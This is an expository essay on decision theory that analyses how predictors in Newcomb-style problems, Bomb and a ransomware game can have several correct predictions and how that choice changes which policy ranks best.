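# When a predictor can be right in more than one way: how its choice changes which policy looks best

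## How a predictor can be right in more than one way

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Some of its most discussed problems contain a predictor, which is a person, program, opponent or overseer that forms an expectation of the agent's behaviour and acts on it. A lender who judges whether an applicant will repay is a predictor, and so is a chess player who prepares against an opponent's favourite opening. The predictor responds to the agent's policy, the full rule for what the agent does after each thing it might observe.

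Writers who set such problems usually stipulate only that the predictor is accurate, but accuracy does not always determine what the predictor does. Sometimes two different predictions would each come true once the predictor had acted on them, so an agent with the same policy can end up rich or poor without the predictor having made a mistake. The ranking of policies may then depend on which prediction the predictor chooses, which the problem description leaves out.

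### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example of a choice under prediction, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to the philosophical literature. In 1974, Nozick wrote Gardner's *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, in which he restated the problem and replied to readers' letters about it.

A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes for an agent. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent cannot see which. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, the being has already put the million in B if he predicted one-boxing, or left B empty if he predicted two-boxing.

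Nozick set out two arguments that lead to opposite answers. One weights each payoff by its probability given the act. If the being is right with probability *p*, one-boxing yields an average of 1,000,000*p* dollars, and two-boxing yields 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*). One-boxing has the higher average when *p* exceeds 0.5005, a threshold that many of the column's readers worked out. The other argument starts from the fact that the million is already in B or already absent. Either way, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only B. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both. Five recommended some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four said that such a predictor could not exist.

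The predictor in this version has almost no choice about what to predict, because the agent observes nothing before choosing. A deterministic policy is then a single act, and only one prediction of that act is correct. The exception is an agent who tosses a coin, since "one box" and "both boxes" are then equally good guesses. Nozick stipulated that if the being predicts that the agent will base the choice on a random event, it leaves B empty. This rule does not follow from the being's accuracy, but without it the problem would not settle what a coin-tosser earns.

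### Transparent boxes and four policies

The predictor has more latitude when the agent can look before choosing. In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes. A still holds $1,000, and B still holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent sees B either full or empty and may respond differently in each case. With two acts available after each observation, there are four deterministic policies.

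Suppose the predictor follows the simplest rule and fills B if and only if it predicts that the agent will take one box. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, trace versions with this rule to papers by David Gauthier and Frank Arntzenius. The rule creates a loop, because the prediction determines what is in the box, the agent sees what is in the box, and what the agent sees may change the act that the predictor was trying to predict. A prediction is consistent if it comes true once the predictor has acted on it and the agent has followed its policy. Mathematicians call such a prediction a fixed point.

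We can find a policy's consistent predictions by checking each of the two possible predictions. The policy of always one-boxing has exactly one consistent prediction. If the predictor expects one box, it fills B, and the agent sees the full box and takes it alone, so the prediction is right. If the predictor expects both boxes, it leaves B empty, but the agent still takes only one box, so the prediction is wrong. The same check on the other three policies gives the following.

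| Policy | If the predictor expects one box | If the predictor expects both boxes | Consistent predictions | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | B full, agent takes one: right | B empty, agent takes one: wrong | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | B full, agent takes both: wrong | B empty, agent takes both: right | 1 | $1,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | B full, agent takes one: right | B empty, agent takes both: right | 2 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
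| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | B full, agent takes both: wrong | B empty, agent takes one: wrong | 0 | undefined |

The bottom row has worried philosophers. An agent who follows this reverse policy always does the opposite of what the predictor expects, so no predictor, however able, could keep to the rule with every possible agent. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work, contains the same warning, and MacDermott and colleagues list this difficulty as one reason people doubt that such problems are well defined.

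The row above it has attracted less attention, although it describes a much more natural agent. She takes only the million if she sees it, and takes the thousand if B is empty. Either prediction would therefore be correct, but she gets $999,000 more if the predictor expects her to take only the million. Neither the rule nor the predictor's accuracy favours one prediction over the other.

Letting the predictor hedge gives it a consistent prediction for the reverse policy, but it also gives it many more consistent predictions for the agent who one-boxes if B is full and two-boxes if it is empty. Suppose the predictor assigns probability *r* to the agent taking one box and fills B with that same probability. The reverse agent takes one box exactly when B is empty, which happens with probability 1 − *r*, so the forecast is right only if *r* = 1/2. The other agent takes one box exactly when B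 is full, which happens with probability *r*, so every forecast from 0 to 1 is right. Her average earnings can then lie anywhere between $1,000 and $1,000,000.

### An accident that changes the winner

When several responses are compatible with correct prediction, the selection rule determines which one a predictor takes. The rule may be a preference, a habit, a coin toss, or a by-product of how a program searches. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) reports that, for some ways of building an AI forecaster, the fixed point depends on where the search starts and on the details of the search procedure.

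The two extreme selection rules are benign selection, where the predictor chooses the available response that is best for the agent, and adversarial selection, where it chooses the worst. A policy's best-case value is what it earns under benign selection, and its worst-case value is what it earns under adversarial selection. These values are equal for the two unconditional policies in the table because each allows only one consistent prediction. For "one-box if full, two-box if empty", the best-case value is $1,000,000 and the worst-case value is $1,000.

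As the problem stands, an agent who wants money can simply always one-box, which earns $1,000,000 under every selection rule. The conditional policy can at most match that amount, and the predictor's choice determines how much less it may earn.

A small change to the set-up alters that. The following variant is invented for illustration. After the predictor has either filled box B or left it empty, and before the agent looks, there is a 1% chance of an accident that empties B. The agent sees whether B is full or empty but cannot tell why. The predictor fills B if and only if it predicts that the agent will take one box provided no accident happens.

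The agent who always one-boxes still has one consistent prediction. In 99 cases out of 100, the predictor fills B and she collects $1,000,000. In the remaining case, she finds B empty, still takes only B, and gets nothing. Her average is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

The predictor still has two consistent predictions for the agent who one-boxes if B is full and two-boxes if it is empty. If it predicts one-boxing, it fills B. She gets $1,000,000 99% of the time. In the other 1%, the accident empties B, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Her average is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. If the predictor instead predicts two-boxing, it leaves B empty, and she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The accident makes no difference in this case because B is already empty.

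So the conditional policy earns $10 more than always one-boxing under benign selection and $989,000 less under adversarial selection. Always two-boxing earns $1,000 either way, and the reverse policy still has no consistent prediction. Which policy is best now depends on the selection rule, which the problem doesn't specify.

An agent who is unsure of the selection rule could put a probability *q* on benign selection and the rest on adversarial selection. The conditional policy then has the higher average only if

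990,010*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) > 990,000,

which requires *q* to exceed 989,000/989,010, or about 0.99999. She would have to be all but certain that the predictor will settle on the prediction that suits her. More frequent accidents lower the bar, though slowly. If the accident happened half the time, always one-boxing would earn $500,000 and the conditional policy $500,500 or $1,000, and the threshold would still be about 0.999. The size of these thresholds comes from the lopsided stakes, in which an agent risks most of a million to rescue an occasional thousand. With other payoffs the balance could look quite different.

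MacDermott and colleagues also reach the figure of $990,010, but by another route. Their predictor is right 99% of the time and predicts only what the agent would do on seeing B full. An agent who has committed to taking one box in that event gets the million 99% of the time, and can take the thousand when the predictor errs and leaves B empty. Only one prediction can be correct, so the figure has no adversarial counterpart.

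Judging policies by their average earnings is contested. Causal decision theory ranks acts by their effects, and evidential decision theory ranks them by how good the news of having chosen them would be. Under either theory, the agent should take both boxes once she can see the million, because her choice then neither causes B to be full nor adds any news about it. MacDermott and colleagues put such agents' average winnings at $11,000 when the predictor is right 99% of the time. Functional decision theory, on which an agent should choose as though setting the output of her whole decision procedure, recommends taking one box, so agents who follow it earn far more on average. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls this recommendation insane in the transparent case. His objection concerns whether an agent who sees the million should leave the thousand behind. It doesn't change how much a person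 with a given policy can expect to earn, which anyone choosing a policy in advance or designing a machine to follow one needs to know.

### Where the freedom comes from

The transparent boxes illustrate one source of freedom, which is that several predictions can be self-fulfilling. Outside the thought experiment, economists and philosophers argued for decades over whether public predictions of social events could be correct, given that people react to them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, traces the debate from Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 claim that correct public prediction was impossible to the 1954 replies by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon. Their replies rest on a fixed-point theorem. Let *f*(*p*) be the probability that an event happens after someone announces the probability *p*. If *f* is continuous, then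 *f*(*p*) = *p* for at least one value of *p*, and a predictor who announces that value is correct. The theorem does not limit how many such values there are.

Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much money and effort go into the firm. Heitzig supposes that announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 the true probability, that announcing 0.9 likewise makes 0.9 true, and that 0.8 also works, but only precariously. An oracle that must name one of these numbers is therefore choosing the firm's chance of success, and the founder's question gives it no basis for that choice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a similar case in which a model forecasts a fall in the market, the people who rely on it sell in response, and the market falls.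 If the model had forecast calm, they might have kept their shares, and that forecast might also have come true.

The predictor can also have a choice when only one prediction is correct, because several responses to that prediction may be equally good for it. The essay *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes an extortionist who considers encrypting a company's data and first predicts whether the company would pay a ransom. If he expects it to pay, he attacks. If he expects it to refuse, he doesn't, since a failed attack would bring him wasted work, bad publicity and police attention. The essay adds these drawbacks to give him a reason to leave refusers alone. Without them, he would neither gain nor lose by attacking a company that he correctly expects to refuse, but the company would suffer a large loss if he attacked.

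A predictor can also be right in more than one way when it makes predictions about situations that never arise. In Arbital's version of the transparent problem, the predictor fills B if and only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing B full. When it leaves B empty, the agent never sees a full box, and nobody finds out what she would have done. Arbital's predictor has a good record because everyone who saw a full box took only that box. Some of those who found B empty have been indignant, and the entry remarks that they are probably wrong about what they would have done, judging by the predictor's accuracy in "the testable cases". They probably are, but the record cannot prove it. A predictor that misjudged a committed one-boxer and left B empty would have exactly the same record, though she would leave with nothing.

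In each of these cases, two of the predictor's responses tie on its stated aim, whether that is accuracy or payoff. The cases differ in what would break the tie. With self-fulfilling predictions, more accuracy cannot break it, because each candidate is already perfectly accurate. The extortionist needs a further preference, though a slight one is enough. Untested predictions require a standard for being right about something that does not happen.

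### Four views

Writers on prediction have treated this freedom in four main ways. MacDermott and colleagues regard it as a gap in the problem statement, which can be closed by specifying which observation the prediction is about. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* treats a predictor that considers what an agent would do in situations that may not arise as another player in a game, and recommends asking what that player's goals are. A third, more cautious approach assumes no particular selection rule and ranks policies by their worst-case value. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which includes Newcomb's problem among its tests, takes a similar approach. The fourth view holds that the agent ultimately determines the outcome. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant accept that a powerful predictor can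 steer an agent by selecting among consistent possibilities, but add that the agent chose its pattern of responses in the first place. Nate Soares, in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), holds that an agent decides by making some outcomes contradictory and leaving others possible.

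## The view that the problem must state what is predicted

Whoever sets a decision problem is expected to say what each option leads to, or at least how likely each result is. The simple transparent-box rule doesn't do this for every agent. It gives two results and no odds for the agent who one-boxes if B is full and two-boxes if it is empty, and it gives no result for the agent who does the reverse. On one view, this leaves nothing for a theory of choice to explain, because whoever set the problem left out part of the description and should supply it.

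In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) calls transparent versions "not entirely coherent" on these grounds. He credits Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, with noticing the agent who always proves the predictor wrong, and adds the agent who proves it right whatever it predicts. He points out that both cases arise because the prediction has a causal effect on the choice in transparent versions, but not when B is opaque. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Arvid Sjölander (2026) complains more broadly that decision theorists often under-specify their models and so cannot compare their answers.

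An earlier dispute was resolved this way. In *Newcomb's many problems*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1975) took "highly accurate" to mean only that the predictor is usually right, and Neal explains why that is not enough. Suppose 99 participants in 100 take both boxes and the predictor expects everyone to do so. It is right 99% of the time, yet every one-boxer finds B empty. The usual calculation in favour of one-boxing assumes that the predictor is accurate among one-boxers and among two-boxers separately. Stating this assumption in the problem removes the difficulty. Perhaps adding a similar sentence to the transparent-box problem would be enough to resolve that dispute too.

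### Naming the observation

Most writers add a sentence specifying which observation the prediction is about. The predictor works out what the agent would do on seeing B full, and fills B if and only if she would then take one box. MacDermott and colleagues use this rule, and so does Arbital. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, take it from a 2006 book by Gary Drescher. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that the prediction therefore depends only on the agent's response to two full boxes, not on what she would do if one were empty.

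Each deterministic policy now fixes the contents of B. The table sets this rule beside two others that are equally precise.

| Policy | B full if she would one-box on seeing it full | B full if she would one-box on seeing it empty | B full if she would one-box in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
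| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |

Under the full-box rule, the two unconditional policies earn the same as before. The agent who takes only the million if she sees it, and the thousand if she doesn't, used to have two consistent predictions and is now certain to get $1,000,000. The reverse policy used to have no consistent prediction. Now the predictor correctly predicts that an agent with this policy would take both boxes if B were full, so it leaves B empty, and she takes only the empty box and gets nothing. Her choice no longer refutes the prediction, because the prediction was about what she would do if B were full.

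The rule also settles the variant in which an accident empties B 1% of the time. The conditional policy still earns $10 more than always one-boxing, and no adversarial case offsets that advantage.

This view also works when the predictor is fallible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a predictor that is right 99% of the time, but they leave open what the agent does if B is empty. MacDermott and colleagues found that the conditional policy averages $990,010 and two-boxing averages $11,000. Specifying what the agent does if B is empty also gives averages of $990,000 for always one-boxing and $10,010 for the reverse of the conditional policy. All four policies have a definite average, so we can apply a theory of choice to them.

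### Why the prediction follows the decision rule

MacDermott and colleagues hold that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule and never on the act itself, and they derive the repair from this general principle. They draw decision problems as causal graphs and give each variable a "mechanism", a second variable that sets how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which in these problems amounts to her policy.

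If the prediction depended on the act, the graph for the transparent boxes would contain the same loop that the simple rule creates. The graph has no loop if it starts from the decision rule. The rule influences the prediction, the prediction determines the contents of B, and the contents and the rule together determine the act. A modeller can then combine any account of how predictions respond to decision rules with any account of how acts respond to predictions, without conflict.

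The loop remains even if the problem makes only a statistical claim, that B is full in 99% of the cases where agents take one box and empty in 99% of the cases where they take two. An agent who one-boxes only when B is empty makes that claim false by following her policy. If one participant in ten did this, no predictor could be right more than 90% of the time unless it turned some of them away. Calling the predictor accurate therefore also assumes something about who will play.

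The philosopher Christopher Meacham makes the assumption explicit and bans such policies. That keeps the predictor accurate, but it doesn't settle what is predicted for an agent whose policy fits both predictions, since she never makes the predictor wrong. The principle of MacDermott and colleagues does better here, because it requires the modeller to state what the predictor does for every decision rule, including hers. But it doesn't require any particular prediction. The modeller could comply, for example, by having the predictor fill box B whenever both predictions would come true, or by having it leave B empty, since predictions depend on decision rules either way.

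### Do the two sides analyse different games?

A physicist and a computer scientist's kind of argument lends this view some further support, though from the opaque-box problem. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, hold that one-boxers and two-boxers are answering different questions. Write *y* for the agent's choice and *g* for the predictor's guess. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting up their joint distribution:

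P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) P(*y*) = P(*y* | *g*) P(*g*).

Their one-boxer, Fearful, uses the first split. The predictor controls its accuracy, P(*g* | *y*), and the agent controls P(*y*). If the predictor is perfectly accurate, her best policy is to take one box with probability 1. Their two-boxer, Realist, uses the other split. The agent controls P(*y* | *g*) and makes her choice independent of the guess, while the predictor controls only P(*g*). Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever P(*g*) is.

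They prove that the agent and the predictor cannot both have the powers that these readings give them. For example, if Realist takes both boxes with probability 3/4 regardless of the guess, no predictor can match her choice every time. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above one half. They conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed" until someone says which game it describes. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) likewise treats both camps as rational people with opposite assumptions about how prediction and choice are linked. Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, go further and argue that a regress prevents the problem from being set up at all, so no added detail could make it soluble.

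Neal rejects the diagnosis because Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. A two-boxer can fully accept that the predictor has this skill. She holds only that her choice doesn't cause the contents of B, and a guess can be statistically linked to a choice without being caused by it. The graphs of MacDermott and colleagues support Neal. Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists can all start from one model of the opaque problem and still reach different verdicts, because they calculate expected value differently. From a complete description of the problem, we could work out what each policy earns, but that would not settle which theory is right.

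Another reason not to rely on Wolpert and Benford here is that their result concerns two sets of demands that cannot both hold, while the demands in the conditional policy's case agree. In their notation, a perfect predictor of transparent boxes requires that *g* equal *y*. The agent who one-boxes exactly when B is full also makes *y* equal *g*, so the two demands together leave P(*g*) free to take any value from 0 to 1. The reverse agent does produce a contradiction like theirs. Wolpert and Benford support the advice to specify the problem fully, but they did not find this particular gap.

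### What the stated rule leaves open

Stipulating the predictor's rule settles it only within the thought experiment. Someone who meets a real predictor must infer the rule from its record, which may not be enough to identify it. Suppose each previous participant would either always one-box or always two-box, whatever they saw. All three rules in the table would then have produced the same history, in which one-boxers left with $1 million and two-boxers left with $1,000. The rules can produce different histories only for agents whose choice depends on what they see.

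In the accident variant, this uncertainty matters as much as the original one. The conditional policy earns its best-case value if the predictor looks at the agent's response to a full box, and its worst-case value if the predictor looks at her response to an empty one. Always one-boxing earns the same in either case. Before adopting the conditional policy, she would have to be as close to certain that the predictor looks at her full-box response as she had to be of benign selection.

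Defenders can answer that this is ordinary ignorance about a matter of fact, and that the fact is sometimes easy to state. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* considers a predictor that simulates the agent's decision. In the transparent problem, the simulated agent must see either a full box or an empty one, and the program settles which. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction could work only by simulating the participant's thoughts, which present technology cannot do for human beings. The predictors he thinks feasible rely on categories of people instead. In a story he takes from Viger and colleagues, an oracle asks a student only whether she studies philosophy, and relies on knowing that most philosophy students take both boxes. The oracle doesn't predict what she would do on seeing a full box as opposed to an empty one, so the repaired rule does not describe it.

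It is also unclear what counts as a correct prediction if an agent decides to toss a coin on seeing B full. The forum post *How to formalize predictors* distinguishes three possibilities. The predictor may know her odds, draw its own independent sample of her choice, or foresee how the coin will land. Neal mentions a convention for the case in which others can observe the odds. A prediction of one-boxing counts as correct if she one-boxes with probability at least 1/2, and a prediction of two-boxing counts as correct if that probability is at most 1/2. With a fair coin, both predictions are correct, so the predictor can again choose between them even though the full-box rule still applies. If it predicts one-boxing, it fills B and she averages $1,000,500. If it predicts two-boxing, she finds B empty and can take only the $1,000.

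Other conventions avoid the tie. The forum post favours independent sampling. Under this convention, the predictor fills B half the time for this agent, and she averages $500,750 if she takes both boxes whenever B is empty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also states its convention as part of the problem. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, a predictor of accuracy *α* forecasts one-boxing with probability *p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*). With $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one, one-boxing is best when *α* exceeds 0.55.

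If the predictor knows the exact odds of an agent's choice, the agent can be left with no best policy. The post's example is a predictor of the opaque-box choice that fills B unless the agent is certain to two-box. Two-boxing 99% of the time earns $1,000,990 on average, 99.9% earns $1,000,999, and certainty earns $1,000. One reader of the post replied that authors should simply say which kind of predictor they mean. They can, but specifying the choice "on seeing B full" is then no longer enough. MacDermott and colleagues suggest treating a coin as something the agent observes before she chooses, so she may see a full box with either heads or tails, and the rule must cover both.

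The ambiguity is harder to remove when the predictor announces its forecast. An empty box can mean "you would have taken both if this had been full", which may be true of someone who now takes one. The announcement "you will take both boxes" is about the act itself, so it has to come true after the agent has heard it. If the agent does whatever she hears predicted, either announcement will be correct. Naming an observation in advance can settle which announcement the predictor makes, but only by adding a rule for choosing between them, since both would still be accurate. The predictor could steer her by choosing which one to announce.

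### Fair problems

The last objection is that choosing the predictor's rule also decides which theory does best. The full-box rule pays people for leaving behind a visible $1,000, which functional decision theory recommends and its two rivals forbid. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* argues that the theory therefore doesn't compete with the others, since it answers a question about which commitments to have. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, compares the case to a prisoner and her clone. He holds that if both are rational, both confess and serve five years, while an irrational pair who kept silent would serve one. On his view, then, a better outcome doesn't prove that someone made a better choice. Sjölander notes that authors on both sides declare their theory the winner without stating a measure of performance.

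Yudkowsky and Soares judge agents by the utility they achieve on average, and they limit the problems to which this standard applies. They accept that a predictor can be rigged, for example to reward only agents who choose whichever action comes first in the alphabet, or to pay $1,000,000 to anyone who follows evidential decision theory. Success in such cases would not show how one should choose. They call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They consider Newcomb's predictor fair because it responds to whether people one-box, regardless of their reasons. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival theory.

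They also admit that the definition is incomplete. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their functional decision theorist, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Only actions matter in this game, yet Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may not. With the transparent boxes, a two-boxer who finds B empty has lost the million because of a choice she never got to make, and it is debatable whether that choice counts as her behaviour in the dilemma.

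Even on a generous reading, fairness restricts the predictor only a little. It rules out filling B for a functional decision theorist and leaving it empty for a causal one with the same policy. All three rules in the table are fair, although which policy is best depends on the rule. Under the unrepaired rule, when either prediction would come true, a predictor that always leaves B empty is fair, and so is one that always fills it.

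## The view that the predictor is a player with preferences

A fair predictor may still leave box B empty whenever either prediction would come true. A person in the predictor's place would usually have a reason for doing so, such as wanting to keep the million. Stuart Armstrong, whose ransomware example appeared earlier, argues in a 2026 essay that many of the predictors in decision theory are really players in a game. The agent should therefore treat them like any other player and ask what they want.

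### Straight and counterfactual predictors

Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of predictor. A "straight" predictor foresees what will happen and does not visibly change the scenario as a result. It may change things the agent can't see, as Newcomb's predictor does when it fills an opaque box. Armstrong says such a predictor lets people play a turn-based game out of order. The agent might as well choose first and let the predictor fill the box to match, and nobody would find that game puzzling.

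A "counterfactual" predictor knows what the agent would have done in a scenario that may not be the real one. The predictor in the transparent boxes problem is counterfactual under the full-box rule, because it predicts what the agent would do if she saw B full, which never happens if it leaves B empty. Another example is the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, who finds a stranger dying in the desert and rescues him only if she expects him to pay her once they reach the city.

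Ordinary games also contain predictions of this sort. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Responders tend to reject lopsided offers, so proposers learn to make fairer ones. A proposer who offers a fair split is acting on a prediction of how the responder would react to a greedy offer that he never makes. Armstrong concludes that a counterfactual predictor is simply another player, whose action is a best response to what it predicts. He holds that one can always rewrite such a predictor as an agent that maximises some utility function and behaves the same way.

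### Bomb

Armstrong applies this to Bomb, a case that the philosopher Will MacAskill devised as an objection to functional decision theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her, and put a bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right, or nothing in Left if the simulation chose Left. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. In a note, the predictor explains that it predicted Right and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

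Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend paying the $100. Functional decision theory recommends taking Left, because an agent whose decision procedure outputs "Left" would almost certainly have found that box empty. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option would give her should choose the one that gives her most.

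Armstrong points out that a straight predictor could not leave an informative note. It simulates the scene the agent will actually face, including the note, so it must write the note before it runs the simulation. It decides whether to plant the bomb only after the simulation, so the agent would find the same note whether or not there was a bomb. An informative note requires a counterfactual predictor, which considers what she would do if she found the note. If she would go Right, it leaves both the note and the bomb, and if she would go Left, it leaves neither.

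MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* calls the original underspecified and rewrites it so that the predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. This matters for an agent who goes Right if she sees a bomb and Left if she doesn't, as most people presumably would. If the predictor imagines her seeing a bomb, it correctly predicts that she will go Right, which costs her $100. If it imagines her seeing an empty box, it correctly predicts that she will go Left, and she pays nothing. Bomb therefore has the same pair of consistent predictions as the transparent boxes. If the predictor tries one scene after another and stops at the first that gives a consistent prediction, its selection rule is the order in which it tries them.

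If the predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, an agent who would still take Left almost always finds the box empty and saves the $100 that Right costs in MacAskill's example, but she accepts one chance in a trillion trillion of burning to death. Her policy has the better average outcome unless she values her life at more than about $10<sup>26</sup>. Armstrong accepts the rare death as a consequence of a good policy, and he compares it with games in which a player accepts a loss in one branch for gains in the others. He doubts that appealing to the word "rational" can settle whether critics are right to judge the branch or defenders are right to judge the policy.

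### The extortionist's missing reason

Armstrong then maps Bomb onto ransomware. The extortionist takes the predictor's place and the company takes the agent's. Encrypting the data corresponds to planting the bomb, paying the ransom corresponds to going Right, and refusing to pay corresponds to going Left. Armstrong's extortionist also loses something if the company refuses, so he attacks only if he predicts that it will pay.

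That loss is the only thing Armstrong added to Bomb, and a numerical example shows how much it matters. Suppose the ransom is $100, the data are worth $10,000 to the company, and, for now, the extortionist predicts perfectly. Let *c* be what he loses by attacking a company that refuses. Armstrong doesn't discuss what happens when *c* is zero, so that part of the table is an inference from his example.

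| Company's policy | Extortionist's payoff if he attacks | His payoff if he doesn't | Company's payoff if *c* is above zero | Company's payoff if *c* is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if attacked | $100 | $0 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Refuse if attacked | −*c* | $0 | $0 | $0 or −$10,000 |

If *c* is above zero, the extortionist leaves refusers alone and refusing saves the company $100. If *c* is exactly zero, he gets nothing from a refuser whether he attacks or not, so he can foresee the refusal perfectly and still do either. Refusing then costs the company $0 under benign selection and $10,000 under adversarial selection, while paying costs $100 under both. If he attacks refusers with probability *a*, refusing costs an average of $10,000*a*, so it is the better policy only if *a* is below 1%.

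The cost could also be negative, since attacking companies that refuse might make other victims readier to pay. The extortionist would then attack refusers, and the company would do better to pay. The tie at zero therefore separates two opposite recommendations, and moving the cost from a cent above zero to a cent below changes the refuser's result by $10,000.

Armstrong added the cost to give the predictor this missing preference. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* adds a similar cost to a blackmail story, in which a predictor wants $100 for keeping an embarrassing secret and making the threat is "slightly costly" to him. Such a cost is plausible for real extortion, but it is an extra fact about the extortionist that doesn't follow from his skill as a predictor.

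A tiny cost deters him only if he predicts perfectly. Suppose he thinks a company with a policy of refusing will give in with probability *e*. Attacking it is worth 100*e* − *c*(1 − *e*) dollars to him on average. If *e* is 1%, the cost *c* has to exceed about $1.01 before he leaves the company alone. If *c* is zero, the slightest doubt makes attacking worthwhile, because he might gain $100 and can't lose anything. A company facing such a person would be unwise to count on benign selection.

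The tie remains even if we call the extortionist a player. Game theorists use two conventions for a player who is indifferent after someone else has committed to a strategy, one favourable to the person who committed and one unfavourable.

### Many utility functions fit the same behaviour

Armstrong's claim that one can always rewrite a counterfactual predictor as a utility maximiser is correct if the predictor always responds to a given policy in the same way. To prove this, let *r*(*π*) be the predictor's response to policy *π*, and give the predictor a utility of 1 for responding to *π* with *r*(*π*) and 0 for any other response. Then *r*(*π*) is its unique best response to every policy *π*.

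However, this construction requires *r*(*π*) for every policy, including those that leave the predictor with a tie, so it takes the selection rule as an input and cannot be used to find it. A modeller who already knows how the extortionist treats refusers can write down a utility function that reproduces his behaviour, but without that knowledge the modeller can write down several functions and has no way to choose among them.

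An extortionist's past behavior may not reveal what attacking costs him. Suppose he has attacked every company that would pay and spared every company that would refuse. This record is consistent with a cost of $50 or of one cent. It is also consistent with a cost of zero and a habit of leaving refusers alone, in which case he could start attacking them tomorrow without giving up anything he wants. If he has met only companies that would pay, the cost could even be negative.

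A forum discussion, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, contains a more extreme example. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A rock would win this game, since it never swerves. One participant explains that a rock has nothing to lose because it is indifferent between all outcomes. Another replies that we could equally say the rock has a chicken player's usual preferences but can't act on them. Both descriptions fit everything the rock does, and a driver who knows it won't move can decide what to do without using either.

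Asking what the predictor wants is more useful when there is evidence of its preferences besides its past responses. An investigator might learn what a ransomware gang loses when an attack fails, or what a program's training rewarded. Knowing only that a predictor wants to be accurate does not break the tie in the transparent problem. A predictor that also had to pay the million itself would prefer to leave B empty, and one that also enjoyed giving money away would prefer to fill it.

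Newcomb stories rarely specify the predictor's preferences. Neal gives an unusually full list of conditions for the opaque-box problem, including that participants do not care about the predictor's wealth, but he doesn't specify whether the predictor cares about it. This doesn't matter in his problem, because only one prediction is correct once a participant's choice is settled. With transparent boxes, more than one prediction can be correct, so the predictor's preferences could determine whether a participant gets $1,000,000 or $1,000.

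### Whether Newcomb's predictor is a player at all

Some writers reject the game-theoretic reading. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, citing a 2018 book edited by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, states that the problem is not a game in the game-theoretic sense, because the predictor's choice depends probabilistically on the agent's choice and the predictor has no order of preference over the possible outcomes.

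The dependence is a weak reason. Players in the standard theory choose their strategies independently, but a strategy can specify a different response to each move another player might make. When one player leads and another follows, the follower's move depends on the leader's. *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* uses this leader-follower arrangement to carry the assumption of predictability from Newcomb's problem to the prisoner's dilemma. Armstrong's remark that a straight predictor only changes the order of play relies on the same idea.

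The objection that the predictor has no preferences is harder to dismiss. Game theorists use the name Nature for a participant that affects the outcome but has no preferences, such as dice or the weather. Wolpert and Benford follow this convention when they give a utility function to every player except Nature. If Newcomb's predictor is part of Nature, it is pointless to ask about its goals. The modeller has to state the probability of each response instead, which leads back to the view that the problem's description is incomplete.

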